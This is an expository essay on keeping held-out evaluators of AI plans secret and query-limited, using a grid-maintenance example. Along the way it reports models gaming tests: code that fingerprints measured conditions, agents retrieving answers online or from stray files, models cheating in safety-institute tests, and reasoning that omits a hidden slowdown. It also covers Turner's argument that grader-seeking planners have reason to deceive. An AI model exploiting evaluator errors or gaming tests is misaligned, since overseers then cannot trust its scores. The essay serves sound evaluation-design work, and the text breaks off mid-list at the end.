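# Secrecy and query limits for held-out evaluators of AI plans

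## Why an evaluator of plans is held out, and how it can be learned

A held-out evaluator judges plans but plays no part in producing them. Developers of AI systems use one when a system searches through many possible plans for those that a scoring procedure rates highly. Every such procedure makes mistakes, so the search finds both good plans and plans that the procedure overrates. A second evaluator that isn't used in the search or in the system's training can tell some of these apart. The idea comes from statistics and machine learning, where researchers set aside part of their data, fit a model to the rest, and test the model on the part they held out. Both checks work only as long as nobody has fitted anything to them.

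### A planner for grid maintenance

For example, a company that runs a power grid has to take lines and transformers out of service for repair. It could use an AI system, the *planner*, to propose maintenance schedules that set the start day of every job. The *developer* is whoever builds, trains and selects the planner. During its search, the planner can query a first evaluator, a fast simulator, without limit. The best schedule it finds then goes to the held-out evaluator, which tests it in 10,000 simulated *cases*, such as a cold week with a failed transformer or a windless week with high demand. The held-out evaluator scores the schedule from 0 to 1 on each case and accepts it if the average score is above a threshold.

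That acceptance or rejection is the *verdict*. A *query* is any submission that gets an answer, even if the answer is only a verdict. The company may set a *query budget*, a number of queries after which it replaces or closes the evaluator. The *transcript* is all the answers the planner or developer has received. The schedule's *measured score* is its average over the 10,000 cases. The company cares about the *true score*, the score the schedule would get over the whole range of situations the cases represent.

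RTE, the French transmission operator, has given outside competitors a task much like this one. *Mixed-Integer Programming for the ROADEF/EURO 2020 challenge* (Gouvine, 2021) describes the task. Each job needs crews and tools in limited supply, and some jobs cannot overlap. A schedule's risk in one simulated scenario is the sum of the risks of its jobs. RTE judged schedules on a blend of the mean risk and a quantile of the risk, so that the worse scenarios carried extra weight. ROADEF, the French operational research society behind the competition, had listed a "hidden set" of problem instances in the competition's 2016 edition.

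### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the planner has 100 equally good schedules, and the first evaluator misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the planner picks the schedule with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. That error averages about 2.5. All 100 errors fall below x with probability Φ(x)^100, where Φ is the cumulative function of the normal distribution and φ is its density. The expected maximum is therefore 100 ∫ x Φ(x)^99 φ(x) dx ≈ 2.5, a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022).

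Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows slowly with the number of candidates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the excess at 0.85 standard deviations for three candidates and about 2 for thirty; for a million, it is still a little under 5.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when candidates differ in true value, as real ones do. For three options evenly spaced in true value, Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected table gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 when there is no gap between neighboring options, 0.54 when the gap is one standard deviation, and 0.21 when it is two. The original table gave 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported. A competent planner reduces this benefit, because a good search tends to end among many schedules of nearly equal merit.

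When the errors are larger for some plans than for others, the search may also choose the wrong plan. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with boxes of gold coins. Nine boxes hold 45 coins each, and the label on each is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. A tenth box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. When the reader generated the nine labels at random, one came out at 60, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. In the grid example, the mislabelled box corresponds to a schedule that depends on conditions the simulator models poorly.

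A statistician can correct the winning score without a second evaluator by treating every score as uncertain and moving it towards the value expected beforehand. The correction needs good estimates of how large the errors are and how much the true values vary. But if a planner drifts towards schedules that the simulator misjudges, past errors are a poor guide to the errors in the schedules it ends up with.

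### An independent second score

A held-out evaluator avoids the need for such estimates. If its errors are independent of the first evaluator's, its error on the winning schedule has mean zero, and the excess of 2.5 disappears on average. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) proves a general version for a judge that gives each candidate several noisy scores. If the selection rule uses all of each candidate's scores in a fixed table, no estimate of the winner's value from that table is unbiased. One fresh score of the winner gives an unbiased estimate, though it is still noisy and may be far off for any single schedule.

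In work on tuning language models, a second, held-out score has caught gains that did not carry over to new questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports on SkillOpt, a program that proposes edits to a model's instructions and keeps those that raise the score on a selection set. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, SkillOpt kept one of 20 edits. The selection score rose from 0.620 to 0.776, but the score on held-out questions fell by 3.22 points. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a selection gain of 6 points came with a held-out gain of 3.6, so part of a selection gain can carry over. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that the reporting method can change whether a tuned system is judged better than its untuned default.

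Independence is a strict requirement. Two simulators that the same engineers built from the same weather records will share mistakes. If their errors have equal spread and correlation ρ, a share ρ of the winner's excess remains, on average, in the second evaluator's score. At a correlation of 0.5, the excess of 2.5 shrinks only to 1.25. Shah and Li derive the same share, and their formula also implies that a larger share survives when a planner selects on the average of several first-round scores. Averaging reduces the errors peculiar to each score but leaves the common ones, which the second evaluator shares. With seven scores averaged and a correlation of 0.1, the winner's excess is smaller, but about 44% of it survives the second evaluation.

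A held-out score is reliable only if the choice of plan does not depend on the second evaluator's errors. This condition fails before the first query if the two evaluators share mistakes. A developer can also violate it later, simply by submitting ten schedules and keeping the one with the highest held-out score. If the ten are equally good, that score is about 1.5 standard deviations too high, because the held-out evaluator was used to select the plan.

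### Three routes to the evaluator

*Leakage* is information about the evaluator that reaches the planner or developer, measured in bits where possible. Someone may see the evaluator's cases or scoring code in training data, in a specification or on a shared server. Verdicts also leak information, because each one rules out some of the evaluators the developer might have been facing. And someone who knows how engineers usually build evaluators may guess what this one contains, without access or queries.

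Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran a loop similar to the grid example, but with programs instead of schedules. Three language models (Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) rewrote programs for graphics processors over many rounds. A rewrite replaced its predecessor if it scored higher on a known set of configurations, and Gallego tested the final program once on a hidden configuration that the loop had never used. Of 53 programs that gained at least 5% on the known configurations, 16 did not keep the gain on the hidden one, though no prompt had asked for cheating. Two of the 16 had reached the limits of the hardware. Nine used *fingerprinting*, which means that they behaved differently under the conditions in which they were measured. One of these ran 8.14 times as fast as the original under the measured conditions and 0.90 times as fast under the hidden one.

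The hidden configuration exposed these programs because the models had no information about it. In three tasks, however, the description given to the models disclosed it by mistake. Four of the winning programs contained special code for it, and all four passed. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the tasks, the special code disappeared. In one case, speed on the hidden configuration fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

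Gallego proves that a one-bit verdict per round, better or not better, is enough to raise a measured score without any improvement, provided that the programs can recognise individual test cases. A model can guess what a hidden test contains when the possibilities are few and standard. For example, if it knows the handful of output lengths commonly used for a cryptographic function, it can write a branch for each. Gallego concludes that a hidden test stays useful only along dimensions that nobody has disclosed or can list in advance. In one task the hidden change was in the statistical distribution of the data, and no model wrote a branch for it, though two of them still settled on methods that suited only the old distribution.

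Either the planner or its developer can learn from the evaluator's verdicts. The developer may wipe the planner's memory after each submission and keep every verdict out of its training. But if the developer then discards three versions of the planner after rejections and ships the fourth, the choice of version still carries information from the verdicts.

To keep the evaluator's contents secret, a company can store the cases privately and mark documents that describe them with a *canary string*, a unique marker that lets others filter a document from training data or detect its presence there. To limit what can be learned from queries, the company can ration them and withhold the reasons for a rejection. It can also use *rotation*, replacing the evaluator or its cases on a schedule so that what anyone has learned goes out of date.

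### Learning the errors and learning the aim

The company wants a developer to learn some things from the evaluator. For example, a rejection may reveal that the company will not leave a hospital on a single line. A planner that learns this makes better schedules, so its true score rises along with its measured score. But another rejection may reveal that none of the 10,000 cases has ice on the lines in April, so a risky April job is not penalized. A planner that learns this raises its measured score without raising its true score, which is called *overfitting to the evaluator*.

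Gallego gives a harmless example. One task description announced three possible settings, and Opus 4.7 wrote a separate branch for each. This looks like fingerprinting, but the model tuned all three branches equally well, and the gain on the hidden configuration was genuine. The harm came when a model wrote branches and then worked only on those that the feedback measured. A developer therefore cannot tell good learning from bad by asking whether a plan reflects knowledge of the test. It has to compare results with the true score, which it can only estimate, and it needs fresh cases to do so.

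### Blind selection, adaptive search and deliberate inference

The planner with 100 equal schedules drew them all up beforehand and took the one that scored highest. Adaptive search, in which each new plan builds on the answers to earlier ones, can exploit the evaluator's errors far more with the same number of evaluations. Suppose a schedule has 100 jobs, each with two possible dates of equal merit. The evaluator makes a small independent error on each date, and over a whole schedule these errors add up to a standard deviation of 1. The planner scores one schedule, then moves one job at a time and notes whether the score goes up. After 101 evaluations it knows which date scores higher for every job. The schedule that combines these dates looks about 5.6 standard deviations too good, against 2.5 for the best of 101 schedules drawn up beforehand. RTE's risk model adds up the risks of the jobs,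 which makes this kind of search possible, at least for the mean. The method needs exact scores, and a bare verdict would reveal much less per query.

In deliberate inference, the planner reasons about which storms and failures an engineer would think to simulate to test the plan, and prepares for those. A limit on queries slows adaptive search but does little against deliberate inference, which needs no queries.

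The outcome alone may not show which process produced it. In Gallego's runs, GPT-5.5 wrote in one response that it knew the benchmark sizes, and it used a shortcut for one of them. On another task, Opus 4.7 produced a program that ran 2.10 times as fast in the measured mode and 0.34 times as fast in the hidden one, and it never mentioned the hidden mode in ten rounds of reasoning. Someone reading the models' reasoning for signs of intent would have caught the shortcut but missed the slowdown in the hidden mode, which was the larger failure.

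### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the arrangement of planner and grader altogether. He argues that a planner whose goal is to find the plans an evaluator rates highest will look for the evaluator's mistakes, because a plan that fools the evaluator serves that goal as well as a good plan does. In his example, a boy whose mother has made him care about her judgement of his schoolwork has a reason to deceive her, which he would not have if she had made him care about working hard. Adding more graders, or cleverer ones, does not remove the planner's motive to fool them. Turner's follow-up, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, adds that an agent's values need not withstand attack so long as they steer its search and are not the thing it is trying to maximise. Such an agent tries to avoid whatever would exploit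 flaws in its own values.

Turner's argument concerns the planner's goal, and it applies most directly to deliberate inference. A planner that aims for approval has much more reason to study the evaluator than one that aims for a reliable grid. But a developer who picks the highest-scoring of the 100 schedules also selects the error that inflated its score, whatever the planner's goal.

One commenter on Turner's argument accepts the danger but replies that people who try to instil good values directly can also get them slightly wrong, and that an agent pursuing slightly wrong values with great force does damage too. The commenter adds that a grader need not be perfect, as long as the agent cannot exploit the grader's errors. Secrecy and query limits aim at this weaker standard. They leave the held-out evaluator's errors in place and are meant to keep the planner and its developer from finding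 them.

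## Hidden test sets and canary strings

The simplest way to stop anyone from fitting a planner to an evaluator is to keep the evaluator's contents secret. Its owner has to decide which parts to withhold, who will store them, and how to test the planner without revealing them.

### What an owner can withhold

An owner can withhold the correct answers, the cases, or the scoring rule. Withholding only the answers works while they are hard to find. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten research questions in a challenge called First Proof and kept their own solutions encrypted until a set date. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that leading models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. But a developer that has the questions can run its best model on them for weeks, or pay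 experts to solve them, and then train on the solutions.

In the grid example, withholding the answers protects almost nothing. The answer to a case is the score a schedule gets on it, and a planner that knows the case can closely estimate that score by running its own simulation. The company therefore has to hide the 10,000 cases and keep them out of the task description, which was not done in three of Gallego's tasks. It could also hide the scoring rule, such as the extra weight on the worst cases. But the rule describes what the company wants, and a developer who doesn't know it will find it harder to produce good schedules.

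Some tests need no secrets at the start. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, presents 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A computer can check a proof without a reference answer, so nothing can leak until somebody publishes a solution. The grid company can't check a schedule this way, because it can't try the schedule on every possible winter.

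### Who holds the cases

FrontierMath, an older set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is private, but one developer holds most of it. As Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. It received the solutions as well, except for a holdout set of which it would get only the problem statements. For Tier 4, a later and harder group, Epoch AI held back some problems entirely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division for the first version of the benchmark:

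| Group | Private problems | OpenAI has problem and solution | OpenAI has problem only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

Nothing technical stops OpenAI from training on the problems it holds. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post that criticised the arrangement, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them.

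The holdout is only a weak check on that promise. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap there would have to reach about 15 points to be significant, so some training on the solutions could have gone undetected.

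In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the 338 that remain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. Withholding solutions from OpenAI now protects much less than it did, because a developer with such a strong model can work out most of them itself.

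ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that test whether a system can learn something new from a few examples. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the series, and no developer owns the tasks. ARC Prize keeps a public set, a semi-private set and a private set, and gives its sponsors no special access to the last two. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which ARC Prize uses for its competition. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which requires sending the tasks to outside servers. The companies must agree to retain no data, but ARC Prize calls the set semi-private because it acknowledges that tasks may leak over time.

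To look for leaks, ARC Prize tracks the gap between a model's scores on public tasks, which anyone can train on, and its scores on semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows over the years, developers may have learned the semi-private tasks too. The gap is hard to interpret for strong models, because a model that scores close to 100% on both sets has almost no gap whether or not anything has leaked. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version.

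### When cases pass through the developer's machines

A finished maintenance schedule is a list of dates, so the grid company can test it on its own computers without sending the developer any test cases. But if the company also wants to know how the planner would reschedule work after a transformer fails, it has to describe the failure to the planner. If the planner runs on the developer's servers, the description passes through the developer's logs and may end up in training data, by design or by accident. Most tests of language models have this problem because they consist of questions that the model has to read.

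A contract can bind developers to keep no logs, but the evaluator can't see whether they comply. Accidental leaks seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 language models.

An evaluator that has a copy of the model can avoid using the developer's machines. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the trained numbers needed to run them. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, for data security. Requests to Fireworks failed so often that Epoch AI settled for a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise. Similarly, ARC Prize selects some open-source entries for verification, checks that their code doesn't log the tasks or contact unknown services,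 and then runs it on the semi-private set. Developers of the strongest closed models rarely hand over their weights, which are expensive to produce and could be stolen.

### Mutual privacy

Until recently, either the evaluator had to show its test cases to the developer or the developer had to give its model weights to the evaluator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a *mutually privacy-preserving* evaluation, in which neither side sees the other's secrets and both can be sure that only the final result is revealed. The paper also gives a safety reason for hiding the test from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to behave safely only on the test tasks or to hide its capabilities on them.

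Trask and colleagues built such an arrangement with a *secure enclave*, a protected mode of a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end, so even the owner of the computer can't read the contents. It also signs a *hash* of the software it is running, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. PySyft, an open-source program from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinates the two sides:

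1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege.
2. Both sides request the signed hash and check it against the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the cases and the scoring code.
4. Each side reads and approves the other's code. A side may black out parts that contain trade secrets, but only if a checking program confirms that those parts call nothing except approved functions, none of which can send data out.
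5. The enclave runs the test and gives the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute rehearsed the double-blind procedure with public material, the old model GPT-2 and a few rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the rehearsal did not protect real secrets. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that did. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed those prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

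The enclave slows the computation by less than 5%. The legal agreements and code review took more effort, and Trask and colleagues call them the main bottleneck.

The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Google's engineers didn't have time to rewrite the model to use only open-source components, so some of the code went uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm the hash, and Google's own services sign and verify the chip's report. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against them, but in the pilot the cloud provider was Google, the company the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from. An independent cloud provider would remove that conflict, if the developer were willing to send its encrypted weights there.

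The grid company could use the same method to test how a planner reschedules. The company and the developer would load the cases and the planner into an enclave, and only the average score would come out. The developer could still learn something about the cases from that score, so the company would have to count each run as a query.

### Canary strings

Enclaves protect cases during a test. A canary string helps when a document about the test reaches the web and a developer's crawler collects it. The test's author generates a long random string and puts it in every test file and every document that discusses the contents. Cooperating developers filter out any training document that contains the string. After training, anyone can ask the model to reproduce the string. If it does so correctly without searching the web, the string was in its training data, because a model can't guess a string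 that long and random.

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, popularised canary strings in 2022. Several later benchmarks included BIG-bench's string within their own canary strings, so that a developer who filtered for BIG-bench's would catch those benchmarks too.

Many developers' filters have missed the BIG-bench canary string, or did not look for it. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have all reproduced it, and so have two models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a model for the string takes only a few questions. One user asked Llama what a canary string was, then asked about BIG-bench's, and then asked it to try to reproduce that string, which it did correctly. The user had first tried a different interface but abandoned it when it ran a web search, which would have made the result meaningless. Given the same questions,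 GPT-4o mini made up a short string.

If a model can reproduce a canary string when asked, that proves at least one document with the string was in its training data. It doesn't prove that the test questions were, because people also quote the string in blog posts and forum threads about canary strings. A wrong answer proves even less, because the model may have trained on copies of the questions that lacked the string, or the string may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorise it.

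Google has chosen not to filter for canary strings. Dave Orr, who has direct knowledge of how Google trains Gemini, says the company searches for the text of benchmark questions and removes documents that contain it, with or without a canary string. Orr considers this the stronger method, though he would use both. Critics think it is weaker and see no reason to ignore a string that is easy to search for. Anthropic's public statements suggest that it does filter for canary strings, and nobody outside the company has explained how BIG-bench's string got into Claude Opus 4.5.

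Orr's argument is good for public benchmarks, since people often copy a question without its canary string. But a developer can filter out questions only if it has them, and the grid company can't share its 10,000 cases with the developer. The company can instead send a canary string, which reveals nothing about the cases, and put the same string in its engineers' design notes and test reports so that the developer can keep those documents out of its training data.

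Both methods miss paraphrases, because a forum post that describes a test case in other words contains neither the marker nor the original text. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who found that paraphrases and translations of test questions get past filters that look for matching runs of words. Canary strings also depend on developers' goodwill, because nobody can make a developer apply the filter, and a developer who wants the test can find it by searching for the marker.

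### Detecting contamination without a marker

Zawalski and colleagues developed a way to look for contamination in the model itself. Their method, CoDeC, takes an item from the suspect dataset and measures how much probability the model gives to its text. It then places another item from the same dataset in front and measures again. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item shows it the style and format, and its predictions usually improve. If the model has memorised the dataset, the extra item teaches it nothing and may disrupt its recall, so its predictions often get worse. For an item x, the change is

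Δ(x) = log p(x | other item) − log p(x),

averaged over the words or word fragments of x. The contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative.

The researchers tried CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. When comparing a dataset that a model had trained on with one it had never seen, CoDeC gave the first a higher score 99.9% of the time. The best of three older methods did so 89.6% of the time. When the researchers deliberately trained models on a chosen dataset, its score always rose above 90%. In one model, OLMo 7B, scores for the training datasets had risen sharply after about 2% of the training, early enough for a developer to notice a leaked test and start again.

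Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning. They checked more than 40 recent models on common benchmarks, and most scored well below that level, though a few came close or stood out on particular benchmarks. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret because some datasets that a model has never seen score as high as 60%. The researchers therefore advise comparing several models on the same dataset.

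A high score doesn't prove that the model saw the test itself. Training on part of a benchmark has raised scores on the rest of it, and training on synthetic imitations can have a similar effect. This is useful for the owner of a held-out evaluator to know, because a developer could train a planner on imitations of the hidden cases without having the real ones.

CoDeC is awkward to use on a secret test, however. It needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text, which developers of closed models may not supply. The tester also has to feed the hidden cases to the model, which exposes them to the developer if the model runs on the developer's machines. About 100 items are enough for a stable score, so an owner with 10,000 cases could expose 100 and keep the rest secret.

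### Answers found during the test

A model that never saw the answers in training can still find them during the test if it has web access or other tools. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this *solution contamination*. In 2025 it used a language model to search the records of its past tests, and staff checked each case of successful cheating by hand. Cybench has 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the agent must recover a secret string. GPT-5 found the string or a walkthrough online in three instances and o3 in one. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in open-source software, o3 looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix in two of 498 tasks.

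These numbers are small, but CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. It also found that models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded. Agents can easily find answers to public benchmarks online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) reports that agents retrieved test questions with their answers from Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, and often said so in their written reasoning. Newer models still cheat in similar ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in the institute's cybersecurity tests, though these figures also include guessing and attacks on the test infrastructure.

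Cutting off internet access would stop the searches, but agents may need it for legitimate work. CAISI left it on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software the tasks required. Even without internet access, the test environment itself can contain answers. In one CAISI test, agents found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that someone had included by accident. NIST advises test makers to consider sharing written solutions only on request, so that crawlers and agents can't collect them.

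Evaluators can allow more web access when their test cases are hidden. Epoch AI lets models search while they work on FrontierMath, since the problems aren't public and mathematicians also consult papers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that every earlier model had failed, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. ARC Prize, however, turns search off for its semi-private tasks because a model may leak a hidden task in its search query.

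## How much each accept or reject decision reveals

Even if the 10,000 cases never leak, the developer finds out whether each schedule passed. A planner can get a bad schedule accepted through repeated attempts, even if it learns nothing from the verdicts. If it submits 20 unrelated bad schedules, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

### Resubmitting until something passes

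The harm depends on how often the planner produces good schedules. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the share of good schedules among those submitted, τ the chance that the evaluator accepts a good one, and f the chance that it accepts a bad one. A submission is then both good and accepted with probability a = τp, and the evaluator accepts a submission of either kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). A planner that makes up to N independent submissions and stops at the first acceptance ends up with a good schedule with probability

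(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More tries raise 1 − (1 − s)^N, the chance that anything passes, but don't change a/s, the share of accepted schedules that are good. For example, if a tenth of the planner's schedules are good, and the evaluator accepts 90% of good ones and 5% of bad ones, a third of accepted schedules are bad. The chance of putting a bad schedule into operation is 4.5% with a single submission and 31.5% with up to 20. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) extends the calculation to a chain of steps, each of which retries until something passes. If the company gets twelve monthly schedules this way, the chance that all twelve are good is (2/3)^12, or less than 1%.

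The 64% figure holds only if the tries are independent, and they rarely are. Iyengar reports that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. With the model's actual solve rate on each problem, ten tries would solve 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Evaluators' mistakes are also concentrated on certain answers. On a related benchmark, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight language models that acted as judges. So 20 near-copies of one bad schedule will mostly get the same verdict, and a planner has to vary its schedules a lot to come close to 64%.

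Submitting new schedules is different from checking one schedule repeatedly. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), a majority vote over independent runs of a check makes errors rarer, but sampling new candidates is a form of search and does not. The company could therefore test every accepted schedule again, using fresh cases because a second run on the same 10,000 would return the same verdict. If the two tests err independently, a bad schedule passes both with probability 0.25%, and the chance of getting one accepted within 20 tries falls from 64% to 4.9%.

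Blind retrying at least preserves the test's value. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example with AI models in place of schedules. One in ten training methods produces an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. By Bayes' rule, a developer who discards every model that fails and tries another method ends up with an aligned model half the time. A developer who trains the model to pass the test probably still has only the original 10% chance of an aligned model, because a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Retrying helps less when aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the others, retrying raises the chance of an aligned model to just 2%.

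The same post acknowledges that developers usually use earlier results to choose what to try next, rather than retrying blindly. When they do, the verdicts begin to leak information.

### From verdicts to a margin of error

If the developer chose a schedule before seeing any verdict, its measured score is the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average exceeds the true score by more than r is at most e^(−2nr²). With n = 10,000 cases, this limit is 5% at r = 0.012, or 1.2 points on a scale of 100. For 200 schedules, all chosen beforehand, the chance that at least one measured score is too high by more than r is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). Keeping that sum to 5% requires a margin of 2.0 points.

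This reasoning fails when the developer chooses schedules in response to verdicts, because the verdicts depend on the cases. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, avoid this problem by counting every submission a competitor could have made, and Gallego uses the same argument. Suppose the developer has a fixed method for choosing each schedule from past verdicts. The first schedule depends on no verdicts. The second depends on one verdict, so it has two possible versions, the third has four, and so on. T verdicts allow at most 2^T transcripts, and each transcript leads to one final choice. In total, there are fewer than 2^(T+1) schedules that the developer could have submitted or chosen.

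The method determines all of these schedules before anyone draws the cases. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each of them, and the union bound covers them all. For a transcript of k bits, the margin is

r = √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2n) ),

where β is the risk of failure that the company is willing to take. The argument also holds if the developer makes some choices at random, because it works for every outcome of the coin tosses. Gallego checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, taking Hoeffding's inequality as given.

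With 200 verdicts, 10,000 cases and β = 5%, the margin is 8.4 points. This means there is a 95% chance that no schedule the developer submits or finally chooses has a measured score more than 8.4 points above its true score, however clever the planner is and whatever it intends. But to be 95% confident of a true score of at least 0.90, the company would have to set its threshold at 0.984, which many good schedules would miss.

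### Capping the acceptances

The company can shrink the margin by ruling out most transcripts in advance. Suppose it announces that it will close the evaluator at the fifth acceptance or after 200 queries, whichever comes first. The number of possible transcripts is then

C(200,0) + C(200,1) + … + C(200,5) ≈ 2.6 billion,

where C(200,j) is the number of ways to place j acceptances among 200 verdicts. That is about 31 bits instead of 200, and the margin falls to 3.6 points. The saving is large because rejections become the expected answer and so reveal little. An unbroken run of 200 rejections is only one transcript.

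| What the developer does | Bits | Margin on 10,000 cases | Cases needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits one schedule, chosen beforehand | 0 | 1.2 points | 3,700 |
| Submits 200 schedules, all chosen beforehand | 0 | 2.0 points | 10,400 |
| Adapts to up to 200 verdicts, with at most 5 acceptances | 31 | 3.6 points | 31,700 |
| Adapts to 200 verdicts without a cap | 200 | 8.4 points | 178,000 |

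*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses a procedure of this kind called SparseValidate. It answers yes-or-no questions about a hidden data set and stops after a fixed number of positive answers.

The company has to set the cap before the first query. If it sets no cap and happens to accept only five of 200 schedules, the margin is still 8.4 points, because the developer could have received any of the 2^200 transcripts. The company can also cap rejections. This helps when a planner is so good that nearly every schedule passes, because a cap of five acceptances would close the evaluator almost at once. A cap of five rejections gives the same 31 bits and leaves the evaluator open much longer.

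Restricting the possible plans also limits the margin. If each of 100 jobs has only two possible dates, there are 2^100 schedules, and the union bound can cover all of them, so the margin stays at 6.0 points no matter how many verdicts the developer collects. Real jobs have more possible dates, however. With 365 for each job, the same calculation gives 17 points, so the company has to limit the verdicts instead.

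### Description length and max-information

Dwork and colleagues put the counting argument in a general form. Suppose an analysis of the hidden data has at most M possible outputs, and for any output fixed in advance, some bad event has probability at most β. If the output depends on the data, the bad event has probability at most M × β. An output that fits into k bits therefore multiplies the risk by at most 2^k. The company can tolerate even a factor of 2^200, because the probability in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks quickly as the margin grows.

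Counting outputs works badly for an evaluator that adds random noise to its answers, as the algorithm Thresholdout does. A noisy answer can have many digits and still reveal little. For such cases Dwork and colleagues define *max-information*. If S is the hidden data set and Y the answer, it is

I(S; Y) = log₂ max [ P(S = s | Y = y) / P(S = s) ],

where the maximum runs over all data sets s and answers y. This is the largest factor by which any answer could raise the probability of any data set, expressed in bits. Max-information of k bits multiplies the risk of a bad event by at most 2^k, just as a k-bit output does.

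The measure is practical for two reasons. First, it can be added across answers, so a 3-bit answer followed by a 4-bit answer reveals at most 7 bits, even if the developer chose the second query after seeing the first answer. Second, processing the answers further can't increase it, so the guarantee still holds even if a developer feeds old verdicts to a stronger model that makes better use of them.

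The more familiar *mutual information* is too weak for this purpose because it averages over all answers. An evaluator could give a useless answer almost every time and reveal the entire data set once in 200 queries, and the average would still be small. Dwork and colleagues give a formula for how much a given amount of mutual information can raise an event's probability. If the event would have a probability of 2^−100 without any leakage, one bit of mutual information can raise it to 0.5%, while one bit of max-information can raise it only to 2^−99.

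### The boosting procedure

A margin of 8.4 points is a worst case, and ordinary developers might never come near it. But Blum and Hardt describe a very simple procedure that inflates scores at the same rate. In their setting, a competitor has to guess n hidden labels, each 0 or 1:

1. Submit k random lists of guesses.
2. Keep the lists that get at least half of the labels right.
3. For each label, submit the guess that most of the kept lists contain.

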